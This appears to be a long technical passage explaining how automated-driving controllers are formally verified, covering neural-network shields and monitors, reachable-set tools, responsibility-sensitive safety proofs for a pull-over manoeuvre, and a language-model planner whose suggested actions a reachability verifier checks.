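
The theorem is about an abstract program, but the car's actual controller is a neural network. ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, connects the two. It converts a control envelope into an arithmetic formula about the values before and after a control decision, and the conversion itself follows the proof rules of dL. For the toy car, with a plus sign marking the new values, the formula is

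p⁺ = p ∧ p + T·v⁺ > 0 ∧ t⁺ = 0.

The controller must leave the position unchanged, choose a velocity that passes the test, and reset the clock. Any controller, whatever its internal design, has the envelope's guarantee if its decisions satisfy the formula.

The motorway network outputs one number each for braking, holding speed and accelerating, and the controller takes the action with the largest number. Prebet and colleagues extended their model to include this choice and proved that it adds no unsafe behaviour. They then simplified the ModelPlex formula and used KeYmaera X to verify that the short version is equivalent, provided that the surrounding software translates the outputs correctly. The short formula amounts to the table above, in which braking is always allowed and the other two actions need their respective gaps.

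This formula has three uses. The simplest is as a runtime monitor, with a fallback controller that overrides the network's action if it violates the formula. VeriPhy, a tool that generates such monitors, also proves that the executable code is correct, including its machine arithmetic.

A shield makes better use of the network's action probabilities than a monitor does. Suppose the gap in the merging case is 42 m and the network gives accelerating a probability of 0.6, holding speed 0.3 and braking 0.1. Accelerating needs a gap of 44.1 m, so a monitor would reject it and brake. *Justified speculative control*, a shielding method by Fulton and Platzer, picks the most probable action that satisfies the formula, which here is holding speed. It can run during training as well as on the road.

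The formula can also verify the network in advance, so that it needs no supervision while driving. VerSAILLE, the method that Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) introduced in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, looks for a state inside the invariant where the network's output violates the formula. For the toy car, the network must satisfy

p > 0 → p + T·v⁺ > 0

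for every p, where v⁺ is its output. With T = 0.5 s, a network that outputs −p passes, because p − 0.5p is positive. A network that outputs −3p fails everywhere. If no failing state exists, the envelope's guarantee carries over to the network for trips of any length. The dL proof has already dealt with the motion, so this check involves only the network's inputs and outputs.

A program cannot try infinitely many inputs one by one. The tool NCubeV instead uses the structure of ReLU networks, a common type that divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, but stopping distance depends on the square of the speed. NCubeV approximates such terms with linear ones, then checks possible counterexamples exactly. It can also list every region of states in which the network fails.

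### A "brake" command that accelerates

Prebet and colleagues could not apply their theorem to the networks supplied with the case study, because "brake" meant different things in the specification and the simulator. In the specification, braking always slows a moving car. In the simulator, the supplied networks raised or lowered a target speed in steps of 5 m/s, and a simple controller adjusted the car's speed towards that target. If a car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" lowers the target to 15 m/s, and the car speeds up.

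This is a grounding failure between the decision and the motion, since a monitor would have approved the command as braking while the car accelerated. Prebet and colleagues trained a new network with a different simulator setting, in which the three actions set the acceleration directly. That setting can also be misconfigured. It takes a pair of numbers for the lowest and highest acceleration, and if a user enters a list of the desired actions instead, the simulator interpolates between the first two without warning.

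### Counterexamples in two networks

The new network, trained in the simulator's standard traffic, failed verification. In 3.6 hours, NCubeV found 14,917 regions of states where the network's action was outside the envelope. Such an action does not always cause a crash, since the driver ahead may not brake. Prebet and colleagues used a representative state from each region to look for crashes in simulation. They found 538 crashes with ordinary simulated drivers, all of which the network could have avoided by braking. When the car ahead made an emergency stop, they found 3,593.

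They attribute much of this to the training traffic. The simulated drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that traffic researchers developed to study congestion, and sudden stops were rare in training. The network also trained with the strongest brakes, although the specification allows weaker ones.

In 1,000 runs behind a car that braked hard, the unsupervised network crashed 996 times, although every run started from a state where the ego vehicle could still stop safely. With either the monitor or the shield, the network never crashed, and its average reward, the simulator's score for a drive, rose from 5.44 to 16.47. The shielded network held its speed in 6.3 per cent of time steps and the monitored one never did, but this extra freedom did not improve the score.

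Prebet and colleagues then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, under harsher conditions. In each control round, other cars had a 15 per cent chance of starting an emergency stop, and 80 per cent of drives began in states where a collision was avoidable. To simplify the task, they fixed the braking strength at 5 m/s². This network completed 1,000 drives behind braking cars without a crash, but NCubeV still found 11,059 counterexample regions in 1.9 hours. Simulations started from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind braking cars.

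These results are compatible. Even for drives like those tested, zero crashes in 1,000 runs would not be surprising if the true crash rate were 0.2 per cent. More importantly, the random starting states came from only a small part of the range that the specification allows, while NCubeV searched all of it. The retrained network's higher crash counts don't show that it was worse, because NCubeV checked it in traffic with up to five cars, compared with two for the earlier network, and a count of regions does not measure how often a car would enter them.

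### Errors in the simulator

In 181 of the ordinary-traffic cases and 40 of the hard-braking ones, the ego vehicle crashed even when it made an emergency stop. The theorem rules out such crashes. The cause was the simulator's use of Euler's method, which advances time in small steps and treats the rates of change as constant during each step.

In the simplest form of this method, a braking car keeps its initial speed throughout a step, so it travels slightly too far. At ten steps per second, a car that brakes from 25 m/s stops 1.25 m too far along, and one that brakes from 20 m/s stops 1 m too far along. The gap between them is therefore 25 cm too small, enough to turn a near miss into a collision. At a hundred steps per second, the error is 2.5 cm. When Prebet and colleagues used finer steps, these spurious crashes disappeared, but almost all the crashes that the network had caused remained.

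The simulator also sometimes produced speeds below zero or above V, so they widened the shield's limits to keep these speeds from switching it off. They call such differences between model and simulator the "model2sim gap", after the better-known gap between simulation and reality. They treated the model as correct and the simulator as wrong because the written specification supported the model. They concede that other projects may have no such document, in which case it may be unclear whether to change the model or the simulator.

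### How far the guarantee reaches

The theorem about the envelope holds for all time and for every permitted choice of its constants. Neither network alone has that guarantee, because both failed verification. A network with a monitor or shield has it only while the model's assumptions hold. The measured positions and speeds must be accurate, the controller must run on time, the other car must stay within its limits, and the brakes must deliver their minimum force. The model also assumes that braking takes effect as soon as the controller commands it. T covers the wait between decisions, but not the time brake pressure takes to build.

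Justified speculative control normally includes a second monitor, which checks whether the surroundings behave as the model predicts. The simulator differed from the model so often that this monitor would have disabled the shield in most states, so Prebet and colleagues reduced the monitor to checking that the current state was inside the invariant. Even the full version would only detect an assumption that had already failed. On ice, for example, it might register that the car is slowing too little when there is no longer room to stop.

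The experiments also used the Python version of the monitor, which lacks VeriPhy's proofs about compiled code. For traffic with more than two cars, the network check assumed that each additional car ahead was faster than the one behind it. The model omits steering and lane changes. It also omits perception, since the simulator gives the network exact numbers. In the merging case, the theorem would apply once the other car is fully in the lane, if the gap is still large enough.

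### Lane changes over a limited time

Other tools can handle lane changes, but their proofs usually cover a fixed period. They compute a *reachable set*, which contains all the states a vehicle could be in at a given time under the assumed limits, and check that it contains no collision. The exact set can rarely be computed, so the tools use an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones.

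Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DRYVR*, developed such a tool for cars whose equations nobody has written down. An engineer supplies a graph of manoeuvres, such as cruising, speeding up and changing to the right lane, with a time window for each switch. A simulator supplies the motion. DryVR runs a few simulations and estimates how quickly nearby trajectories can separate, using a bound of the form

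distance after t seconds ≤ initial distance × K·e^(γt).

For example, if K = 1 and γ = 0.2 per second, two trajectories that start 10 cm apart can be 74 cm apart after ten seconds and 5.5 m apart after twenty. Expanding each simulated trajectory by this amount gives a tube that also covers its neighbours. The tube's growth is one reason long periods are difficult.

DryVR learns K and γ from samples. To be 99.9 per cent confident that the bound fails in less than 1 per cent of cases, it needs 691 independent samples. One simulation supplies many data points, and in experiments, bounds learned from more than 20 simulations held at over 99.9 per cent of the points tested. The guarantee is weaker than a dL proof because it depends on the learned bound being correct, but the tool is automatic. It verified in under a minute that a car could merge behind another from one range of starting positions,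 and it found that the two could come too close from a different range.

Fan and colleagues also prove a condition under which safety extends beyond the time limit. If every state in which a sequence of manoeuvres can end is also one of its permitted starting states, and one run of the sequence is safe, then any number of repetitions is safe. The set of starting states then serves the same purpose as p > 0 does for the toy car.

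Verse, a later tool from the same university, adds road maps and sensors. Li, Braught and colleagues (2026) describe a version in which users write each vehicle's decision rules in Python and the tool translates them into a hybrid automaton. It verified a seven-car scenario in 90 seconds on a laptop. It can account for a sensor error of up to half a metre by considering every reading that the error could produce. It also showed that decision rules safe on straight lanes could lead to a violation on curved ones.

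Verse gives up some precision for this speed. In a test with a line of braking cars, the true smallest gap was between 11.5 and 12.9 m, but Verse could guarantee only 11.1 m for two cars, 7.7 m for three and 4.3 m for four. It stores reachable states as simple boxes, which also include states the cars can't reach, and this excess accumulates along the line. If this trend continued, a fifth car would bring the guaranteed gap below the required 1 m, and Verse could no longer verify a safe line of cars. JuliaReach, a more precise tool, guaranteed about 11.9 m each time but took 21 to 42 times as long.

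Verse also cannot represent a car that continuously adjusts its acceleration to a neighbour's position, as many cruise controls do, because cars in its models influence each other only when they switch modes. Li and colleagues add that their sensor model does not capture the errors of learned perception, which vary with light and weather.

### Steering in Autoware

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, October 2026) applies dL to Autoware, an open-source driving system also used on real roads. The study covers the component that turns a planned trajectory into steering and acceleration commands. This component is the last step between decision and motion, and it handles steering, which the motorway model leaves out.

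Autoware's own control law is too complicated for a convenient proof, so Ishii adapted a simpler model by Bohrer and colleagues. It describes a target point on the trajectory as seen from the vehicle, at a distance x ahead and y to the left. If the vehicle drives at speed v along a curve of curvature k, the point moves according to

x′ = v(ky − 1), y′ = −vkx.

On a straight course k is 0, and the point approaches at speed v. The controller may choose any curvature and acceleration that satisfy certain conditions. Using KeYmaera X, Ishii proved that the vehicle then stays within a set margin of the arc to the target and that, if it arrives, its speed is in the intended range. A further theorem shows that, while the target is still ahead and the vehicle is moving, some sequence of accelerations will bring the vehicle there, but it does not show that Autoware's controller picks such a sequence.

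To find out how often the real software fits the model, Ishii recorded simulated drives on 163 routes in Shinjuku, Tokyo, and divided them into short stretches, each leading to one target point. The table gives the results for a margin of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed. AWSIM is the more detailed of the two simulators.

| Outcome | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Met all conditions and reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
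| Met all conditions but missed the target | 0% | 0% |
| Began outside the model's assumptions | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Broke a condition on the way | 6.8% | 11.5% |

The second row supports the model, since the vehicle reached the target whenever it met the conditions. The last two rows show that the proof did not apply to about a sixth of the stretches in the simple simulator and nearly a quarter in AWSIM. These figures exclude 7 routes in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM where planning or control failed and left no log. Failures were more common on very tight curves (radius under 5 m), but Ishii could not identify the cause.

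The monitoring took place after the drives, so it measured how often the theorem applied but did not correct the vehicle. Ishii leaves collision avoidance to future work. The motorway theorem and the Autoware theorem can't simply be combined into a proof of safe steering around traffic, because neither model contains both steering and another car.

### What machine-written proofs change

Proofs like these have taken a lot of expert time. Ishii, for example, had to redo the proofs for the borrowed model because newer releases of KeYmaera X no longer supported some of the original proof commands. In 2026, language models reduced the effort needed for much of this kind of work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of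 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines.

Nobody has to read all those lines to trust them. As Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction*, it doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense, because a small proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again. The same approach should suit driving proofs. A model could propose an invariant for KeYmaera X to check, or write a proof that a monitor's compiled code evaluates the right formula. The Python monitor in the motorway study had no such proof.

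NCubeV's running time grows exponentially with the size of the network it verifies, so Prebet and colleagues reduced their network to 32 neurons. Using a language model to write proofs does not remove that growth.

It also doesn't supply the facts that a driving proof assumes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs also rely on assumptions, listing inputs below 64 MB and a modelled processor and operating system. But a processor has a published instruction set that defines what each command does. For a car, engineers have to measure the minimum braking force on worn tyres and wet roads, and decide how hard the driver ahead might brake. They also have to make sure that "brake" refers to the same command in the proof and in the vehicle, because a proof checker would accept a theorem about the wrong command.

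## A pull-over manoeuvre with a proof of safety and arrival

The motorway theorem rules out collisions, but a car can satisfy it by braking to a standstill in its own lane. Sometimes a car has to reach a particular place. If it can no longer drive itself and nobody takes the wheel, for example, it should stop on the hard shoulder. Researchers at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, working with Mazda, have proved that a controller can guarantee that the car gets there safely, provided that the surrounding traffic behaves as they assume. They started from responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which researchers at Mobileye, Intel's driver-assistance company, introduced in 2017.

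### Responsibility-sensitive safety

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes an RSS rule as a condition paired with a *proper response*. The car can check the condition from current positions and speeds, and the proper response is a control strategy to run when the condition is about to fail. A theorem shows that no collision follows if the response starts while the condition is true.

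Such a theorem needs assumptions about other road users, because a car boxed in on all sides cannot avoid a crash if the cars around it close in. RSS therefore assumes that all road users follow five informal principles. They must not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on their right of way, and they must take care where visibility is poor and avoid a crash if they can do so without causing another. If everyone complies there are no collisions, so any collision means that somebody broke a rule. Mobileye wanted definitions exact enough to determine who. Its paper *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, which applies the rules to typical crash situations in the United States, objects that notions such as "blame" are still a matter of interpretation.

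For one car following another in a single lane, the condition is that the gap is larger than

v·t + a·t²/2 + (v + a·t)²/(2b) − w²/(2c),

or larger than zero if this number is negative. The symbols are those of the basic stopping-distance formula, apart from a, the hardest acceleration of the ego vehicle, which RSS assumes throughout the reaction time. This is the motorway controller's condition for accelerating, written differently, so with a = 2 m/s² the merging case again needs 44.1 m. The proper response is to brake at b, which RSS sets at a comfortable rate, after at most t seconds.

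Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved the following-distance theorem in KeYmaera X, the prover used for the motorway controller. They also proved that the distance is minimal: if the cars start any closer, some permitted behaviour ends in a collision. A manufacturer that finds the gap too long therefore has to change the values it puts into the formula. They proved the same two results for cars driving towards each other on a narrow road, where both must brake and the required distance is the sum of two stopping distances. Sideways motion is still open. The proofs do not carry over directly, because a car has to stop before it can reverse but can drift left and then right without stopping.

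The RSS condition does not fix the exact acceleration, but real software has to pick a value. Strauss and Mitsch wrote a controller that always picks the same one and proved that it can reach only states that the general rule also allows. Because of this relation, called *refinement*, the safety theorem also holds for the specific controller. They then translated programs of this kind into Python using rules that they proved correct under the simplifying assumption that the computer calculates with exact real numbers. They also simulated a faulty controller that accelerated for one time step too many and hit the car in front. A monitor derived from the proof raised the alarm at that step, when the proper response would still have prevented the collision.

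### Safe but in the wrong lane

The pull-over takes place on a road with two traffic lanes and a shoulder, which counts as lane 3. The ego vehicle is in lane 1, behind car 3. Cars 1 and 2 are in lane 2, with car 2 in front. The ego vehicle must stop at a marked point on the shoulder.

Under the following-distance rule alone, the ego vehicle slows down whenever it gets too close to car 3. This avoids a collision, but the ego vehicle may travel alongside car 1, with no gap to move into, until it has passed the marked point. The rule specifies how to keep a safe distance but not how to pull over. To get across, the ego vehicle might have to speed up and merge in front of car 1, or slow down and merge behind it, and the distance to car 3 does not determine which is better. Speeding up also lengthens the stopping distance, so the ego vehicle could merge and then overshoot the marked point.

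Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic*, extended RSS to cover such goals. They write their theorems in the form

{A} α {B} : S.

This means if A is true when the control program α starts, then α finishes, B is true at the end, and S is true throughout. Here B is "standing at the target on the shoulder" and S is "at least the RSS distance from every car ahead". The researchers choose α and use the logic to help work out a suitable A.

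The notation comes from Floyd–Hoare logic, a standard method for proving programs correct. The group added differential equations to describe the motion. Hasuo (2023), in *Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles*, considers the extended logic theoretically close to the differential dynamic logic of the previous section, but simpler for the engineers who write the proofs. Its main practical advantage is that proofs can be joined. If {A} α {B} and {B} β {C} hold, then running α and then β leads from A to C. A long manoeuvre can therefore be a chain of short ones, provided each ends in a state where the next may begin.

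### Working backwards from the shoulder

The derivation starts with the last step because only that step has a known goal. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) sets out the four steps for the case where the ego vehicle merges between cars 1 and 2.

In the last step the ego vehicle is already on the shoulder. It cruises for a while, then brakes at b and comes to rest at the target. Braking from speed v takes v²/(2b) metres, so the starting condition is

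distance to target ≥ v²/(2b).

A car travelling at 10 m/s, 60 m from the target, needs 12.5 m to stop if it brakes at b = 4 m/s². It therefore cruises for 4.75 seconds and then brakes for 2.5 seconds.

The step before that is the move from lane 2 to the shoulder. The condition above must hold when the move ends, and the ego vehicle must keep its distance from car 2 during the move. A sufficient starting condition is that the ego vehicle is in lane 2, no faster than car 2, at least the RSS distance from it, and at least v²/(2b) from the target. The last requirement comes from the condition above. It still holds after the lane change because the ego vehicle brakes if the remaining distance gets short, and while it brakes at b, the distance to the target and the distance needed to stop shrink by the same amount.

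Moving from lane 1 to lane 2 works similarly, except that the ego vehicle is partly in both lanes for a time and has to keep its distance from car 3 as well as car 2. To prepare for this move, the ego vehicle must first reach the speed of car 2 and have the RSS distance both to car 2 in front and to car 1 behind. Depending on where it starts, it accelerates, cruises, brakes or does several of these in turn, and each combination has its own starting condition.

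The group derived a second chain for merging behind car 1. The final condition A holds when at least one of the starting conditions is true, and the car then runs the matching sequence. A car that satisfies A for "accelerate and merge in front" therefore has enough road left to stop after overtaking, because the derivation carried that requirement back through all four steps. According to the National Institute of Informatics' *A New Method for Mathematically Proving the Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (2022), deriving the rules for one complex scenario takes a few weeks with the group's software.

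### Handing over to the proven controller

A car that always drove by these rules would be uncomfortable, and the rules cover only a few situations. The group therefore uses them in a Simplex architecture, where a decision module switches between an unverified planner and a small verified controller. RSS suits this division because the decision module can monitor its condition and the verified controller can run its proper response. Once the condition holds again with some margin, the planner resumes control.

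The decision module works in cycles, so it has to switch before the condition fails. Kobayashi and colleagues modelled this delay for the last step of the pull-over in Event-B, a method that adds detail to a model in stages and proves each stage consistent with the one before. Their attempts at the proof led them to the rule that the module must switch if two more cycles of full acceleration could break the condition. With cycles of 0.1 seconds, a car at 10 m/s that can accelerate at 2 m/s² would have to switch about 15.6 m before the target, although it can stop in 12.5 m.

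A harder problem is that the proof of arrival assumes that the other cars hold a constant speed. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, added a second fallback for when they do not. The planner falls back on the goal-aware controller, which in turn falls back on plain RSS. To reason about this they split S into an assumption and a guarantee, and write

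A : [P] α [Q] : G.

A is what the surroundings must do throughout, P is the starting condition, Q is the result and G is what the controller ensures throughout. Two such statements were proved about the same pull-over program. If the other cars keep a constant legal speed, the ego vehicle keeps its distance and ends at the target. If the other cars change speed, the ego vehicle still keeps its distance from the cars ahead, but it might not reach the target.

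The delicate step in the second proof is the handover to the plain RSS controller, which is safe only if its starting condition holds when it takes over, possibly in the middle of a manoeuvre. That condition is keeping the RSS distance, which the goal-aware controller does throughout. When the ego vehicle is about to change lane, the decision module also checks the distances in the target lane.

Two controllers could also pass control of the car back and forth forever. Eberhart and colleagues show how to prevent this by limiting the number of switches or using timers. For the complete system, including the planner, they state only the weaker theorem that if the manoeuvre ends and the other cars have kept their speed, it ends at the target. The full guarantee of arrival applies only to the verified controllers beneath the planner.

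### Simulated pull-overs

Hasuo compared three versions of a car in two simulated pull-overs.

| | Planner alone | Planner with RSS | Planner with goal-aware RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | Cut in dangerously | Never reached the shoulder | Braked, merged behind car 1 and arrived |
| Scenario 2 | Arrived, slowly | Arrived, slowly | Accelerated, merged in front of car 1 and arrived |

In the second scenario, the proof had established in advance that overtaking would leave enough room, so the car could accelerate where the others hesitated. But the two scenarios are selected examples and do not show how often goal-aware RSS does better.

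Eberhart and colleagues tested the double fallback on a research planner from Mazda, which generates many short candidate paths at each time step and picks the one with the lowest cost. They varied the target, the starting positions and speeds, and whether and when other cars braked. There were no collisions, and the ego vehicle reached the target in every setting where the other cars did not brake.

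They describe two runs in which car 2 did brake. The theorem did not guarantee arrival in either. The ego vehicle started at 14 m/s and the others at 10 m/s, with car 1 two metres behind the ego vehicle, car 2 30 m ahead and car 3 90 m ahead. In one run the target was 180 m away. The goal-aware controller soon took over from the planner and began accelerating to merge in front of car 1. Then car 2 braked at 3 m/s² for half a second, which violated the constant-speed assumption, so plain RSS took over and braked in lane 1. The original plan was still provably safe afterwards, and the goal-aware controller completed it. In the other run the target was only 120 m away and car 2 braked for two seconds, slowing from 10 to 4 m/s. The original plan was no longer safe, so the controller let car 1 pass and merged behind it.

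### Turning across oncoming traffic

At a junction, even stopping can be dangerous, because a car may come to rest in somebody's path. In *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023) studied an ego vehicle turning right across oncoming traffic in a country that drives on the left. They fixed the proper response as "brake to a stop as quickly as possible" and used a program to work out when that response is safe.

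The program divides the encounter into discrete situations, according to whether each car is before, inside or past the area where their paths cross, and whether it is braking. It marks every situation with both cars inside that area as forbidden, then works backwards from those situations, solving the equations of motion as it goes. The other driver may accelerate or brake freely until the ego vehicle enters the crossing area, and must then brake after a reaction time. The result is a formula about the positions and speeds of the two cars. The derivation took a couple of minutes, with a few simple hints from the researchers.

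They tested the formula on 2,916 combinations of starting positions (5 to 45 m from the centre of the crossing area) and speeds (3 to 18 m/s). For each combination they simulated eight behaviours of the other driver, from braking at 5 m/s² to accelerating at 2 m/s², for a total of 23,328 runs.

| | Formula true | Formula false |
|---|---|---|
| Collision in at least one of the eight runs | 0 | 558 |
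| No collision | 2,296 | 62 |

The zero confirms that the program derived the formula correctly. It is weaker evidence about real junctions because the simulated driver obeyed the same assumptions as the driver in the proof. The 62 combinations in the last cell, about a tenth of all the cases the formula rejected, look like false alarms. Some may be real dangers, though, because the simulation tried only eight constant accelerations and the formula covers everything in between. In some of the rejected cases, only one or two of the eight runs ended in a collision, and tests that sample a few behaviours could easily miss those collisions.

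### Assumptions and objections

The theorems hold for any permitted braking rates and reaction time, even carelessly chosen ones, so proving them doesn't show that the chosen values are sensible. The choice determines how cautious the car is. Hasuo cites one set of values, with comfortable braking at 4 m/s², emergency braking at 8 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. In the merging case, these values require a gap of 64.5 m, while the constants that the Munich group chose for German motorways require 19.7 m for the same two cars. Strauss and Mitsch found a similar sensitivity when they simulated cars driving towards each other. The cars came to rest much closer together with a reaction time of one second than with six.

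Hasuo answers that the values should come from traffic law, regional custom and vehicle specifications, and that public bodies can set them. The IEEE 2846 standard is the most prominent effort in which RSS has played a part. The National Institute of Informatics reported in 2022 that Intel was already applying RSS to its products, and Strauss and Mitsch describe RSS as the basis of Mobileye's self-driving car.

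Other drivers may also behave irresponsibly. Haydon and colleagues argue that it is realistic to assume compliance, because safety architectures can enforce the rules in automated cars and the rules for pedestrians are mild, such as not running onto a motorway. The assumption is harder to defend for human drivers. The second pull-over theorem, for example, assumes that every driver behind the ego vehicle keeps the RSS distance, but 37 per cent of vehicles in the German motorway recordings failed a similar distance formula. RSS can still establish that the ego vehicle was not to blame for being hit from behind, which matters to manufacturers and insurers, but this does not prevent the crash.

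The constant-speed assumption is even stricter because, taken literally, it requires all three other cars to have exactly zero acceleration. This works in a simulator, but human drivers constantly vary their speed and sensors add noise. On a real road, control would therefore keep switching from the goal-aware controller to plain RSS unless engineers allowed some tolerance, which the proof would then have to cover. The model of Eberhart and colleagues also omits steering. It represents the lane as a number, which is 2.5 while the car is moving from lane 2 to lane 3, so another component has to ensure that the wheels carry out the lane change.

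Each scenario also needs its own rule and proof, and there are many scenarios. An incomplete set of rules can be dangerous if engineers rely on it in scenarios it doesn't cover. Haydon and colleagues cite tests in which a simulated car using an existing RSS software library behaved dangerously at a junction because the library in effect applied the following-distance rule there. Hasuo replies that a Simplex architecture can use whatever rules exist and rely on the planner elsewhere, and that the collection can only grow because a proven rule stays proven. The two-minute derivation at the junction suggests that it could grow quickly, although people still have to model each scenario. The National Institute of Informatics describes its rules as a kind of "mathematical road traffic law" and has invited people at a live demonstration to try to make a car that follows them crash.

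Finally, every RSS condition is calculated from measured positions and speeds. Hasuo lists errors in position and in object recognition as an open problem, and points to work on rules that tolerate a known measurement error, on networks that output confidence estimates, and on comparing different kinds of sensor. A tolerance helps if the car ahead is two metres closer than measured, but not if the system has failed to detect an object or has misclassified an event, as in the Cruise accident of October 2023, when a car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was.

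## A language-model planner checked by reachable sets

Deriving the pull-over rules took weeks of work for one scenario. *Online verification* avoids this by doing the proof in the car. Many times a second, software computes where every road user could be over the next few seconds and checks the current plan against the result. Nobody has to foresee the scenario, and the plan can come from any source, including a language model. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) describes such a system, built at the Technical University of Munich. A general-purpose language model suggests driving actions, and a verifier rejects any it can show to be unsafe.

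### From a scene description to formulas

The language model in SanDRA receives text, not images. Software fills in template sentences from the map, the planned route and the list of detected objects. These sentences describe the road type, the weather, the neighbouring lanes and the ego vehicle's speed. They also give the lane, distance and speed of each relevant vehicle nearby, and sometimes the time until a collision. A passenger can add a command such as "drive faster". The prompt also lists the available actions, so the model cannot choose a lane change on a road with one lane. The model has to reason step by step and then return a ranked list of action pairs, usually three, each with one action for speed and one for the lane.

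A fixed table then turns each action into temporal logic. In the formulas below, a is the ego vehicle's acceleration in m/s², and ◇□ means "from some moment on, always".

| Action | Formula |
|---|---|
| KEEP | □(−0.2 ≤ a ≤ 0.2) |
| ACCELERATE | □(a > 0.2) |
| DECELERATE | □(a < −0.2) |
| STOP | ◇□(standing still) |
| FOLLOW-LANE | □(in the current lane) |
| LEFT-LANE | ◇□(in the lane to the left) |
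| RIGHT-LANE | ◇□(in the lane to the right) |

"Always" covers only the planning horizon, which was between 0.4 and 3 seconds in the experiments. "Standing still" includes speeds up to 0.1 m/s, to allow for measurement error.

None of the seven formulas mentions another vehicle, so there is no formula for "yield". The nearest pair in the merging case is DECELERATE with FOLLOW-LANE. An ego vehicle that slows from 25 m/s to just under 24.5 m/s over 2.5 seconds satisfies both, whatever happens to the gap. The rest of the meaning of "yield" has to come from the ban on collisions and from traffic rules, which SanDRA joins to each pair with "and". Lin and colleagues used three of the German rules that their group had already formalized: keep a safe distance, do not brake abruptly without reason, and obey the speed limit. The safe-distance rule makes the ego vehicle open a gap behind a car already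 ahead, but none of the three determines which car should go first. An engineer would have to add a priority rule, such as the group's rule for junctions, to give "yield" its legal meaning, and the framework allows this.

The lane formulas also allow more than their names suggest. By the printed definition, a car is "in" a lane as soon as its outline overlaps that lane. A car that straddles the line for the whole horizon therefore satisfies both FOLLOW-LANE and LEFT-LANE, although a good trajectory planner would not produce such a trajectory.

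### Predicting every lawful motion

To check an action pair, the verifier needs a forecast of which parts of the road other vehicles may occupy. SanDRA uses two kinds. One is each vehicle's most likely trajectory, which was calculated in the closed-loop simulations by assuming constant speed. The other is a *set-based prediction*, which covers every motion that stated assumptions allow.

*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) lists the assumptions, most of which come from the Vienna Convention. Other vehicles have limited acceleration and do not reverse in their lane. They stop accelerating once they reach the speed limit multiplied by a chosen factor, which allows for some speeding. They stay on the road and change only into lanes with the same direction of travel. They keep a safe distance when they follow the ego vehicle or merge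 in front of it, and they do not speed up while it overtakes them.

Even with these limits, the predicted region grows quickly. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, can brake or accelerate at 5 m/s², and has an assumed top speed of 13.9 m/s. The positions it could have reached span about 5 m after one second and 16 m after two. After three seconds they span 30 m, because the car might have stopped or driven on at top speed. Lin and colleagues used a horizon of 1.6 seconds with set-based prediction and 3 seconds with most likely trajectories.

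Drivers do not always obey the law, so CommonRoad's *SPOT*, the tool that computes these predictions, drops an assumption for an individual road user once it detects a violation. If a car drives onto the wrong side of the road, for example, its predicted region expands to include that side. This does not help if the first sign of the violation comes too late for the ego vehicle to react.

Hidden traffic needs separate treatment. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, add "phantom" vehicles and pedestrians where real ones could be out of sight, and predict their motion in the same way as for detected traffic. The plan for a left turn across a road with a blocked view must then avoid the phantoms too. The method assumes that the sensors detect everything inside the field of view, so it doesn't cover a visible pedestrian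 whom the perception network misses. Because SanDRA builds its prompt and its safety check from the same object list, such a pedestrian would be absent from both.

### Empty and non-empty sets

The verifier then computes the ego vehicle's reachable set. It starts from the car's current state, applies every permitted acceleration for one time step, and removes all states in which the car would overlap a predicted region or break the formula. It repeats this until the end of the horizon. If no states remain at some step, it rejects the action pair and tries the next one on the list.

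SanDRA over-approximates this set by modelling the car as a point that can accelerate by up to 6 m/s² forwards or backwards and 4 m/s² sideways. The point can do everything the real car can do and more, so if the set is empty, the car has no way through either, and rejecting the action is sound relative to the forecast. With set-based prediction, an empty set shows that no motion avoids every position that other road users might take. The action might still have ended well, because each of them will take only one path.

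A non-empty set proves less, because the remaining states may be ones that only the point can reach. Suppose the ego vehicle is moving at 2 m/s and has to move 3.5 m sideways to pass an obstacle. The point does this in 1.3 seconds and travels 2.6 m forwards. A real car with a turning radius of 5 m travels about 4.8 m forwards in the same manoeuvre. If the obstacle is 3 m away, only the point gets past, so the set for "keep speed and change lane" would be non-empty although the car cannot carry out that action.

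A set that is too large makes the check stricter for other vehicles but more lenient for the ego vehicle, because for the ego vehicle the question is whether at least one good motion exists. Lin and colleagues call an action "verified as safe" when its set stays non-empty, but this test alone cannot support a safety proof. It does give a trajectory planner a smaller region to search. If the planner finds a concrete trajectory there, software can check it directly; otherwise, the car needs another plan.

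### The trajectory held in reserve

That other plan is the *fail-safe trajectory*, an emergency motion that SanDRA computes in parallel. The car uses it if no action passes the check or if the language model responds too late. The method comes from Pek's dissertation and Pek and Althoff's 2021 paper, *Fail-Safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*.

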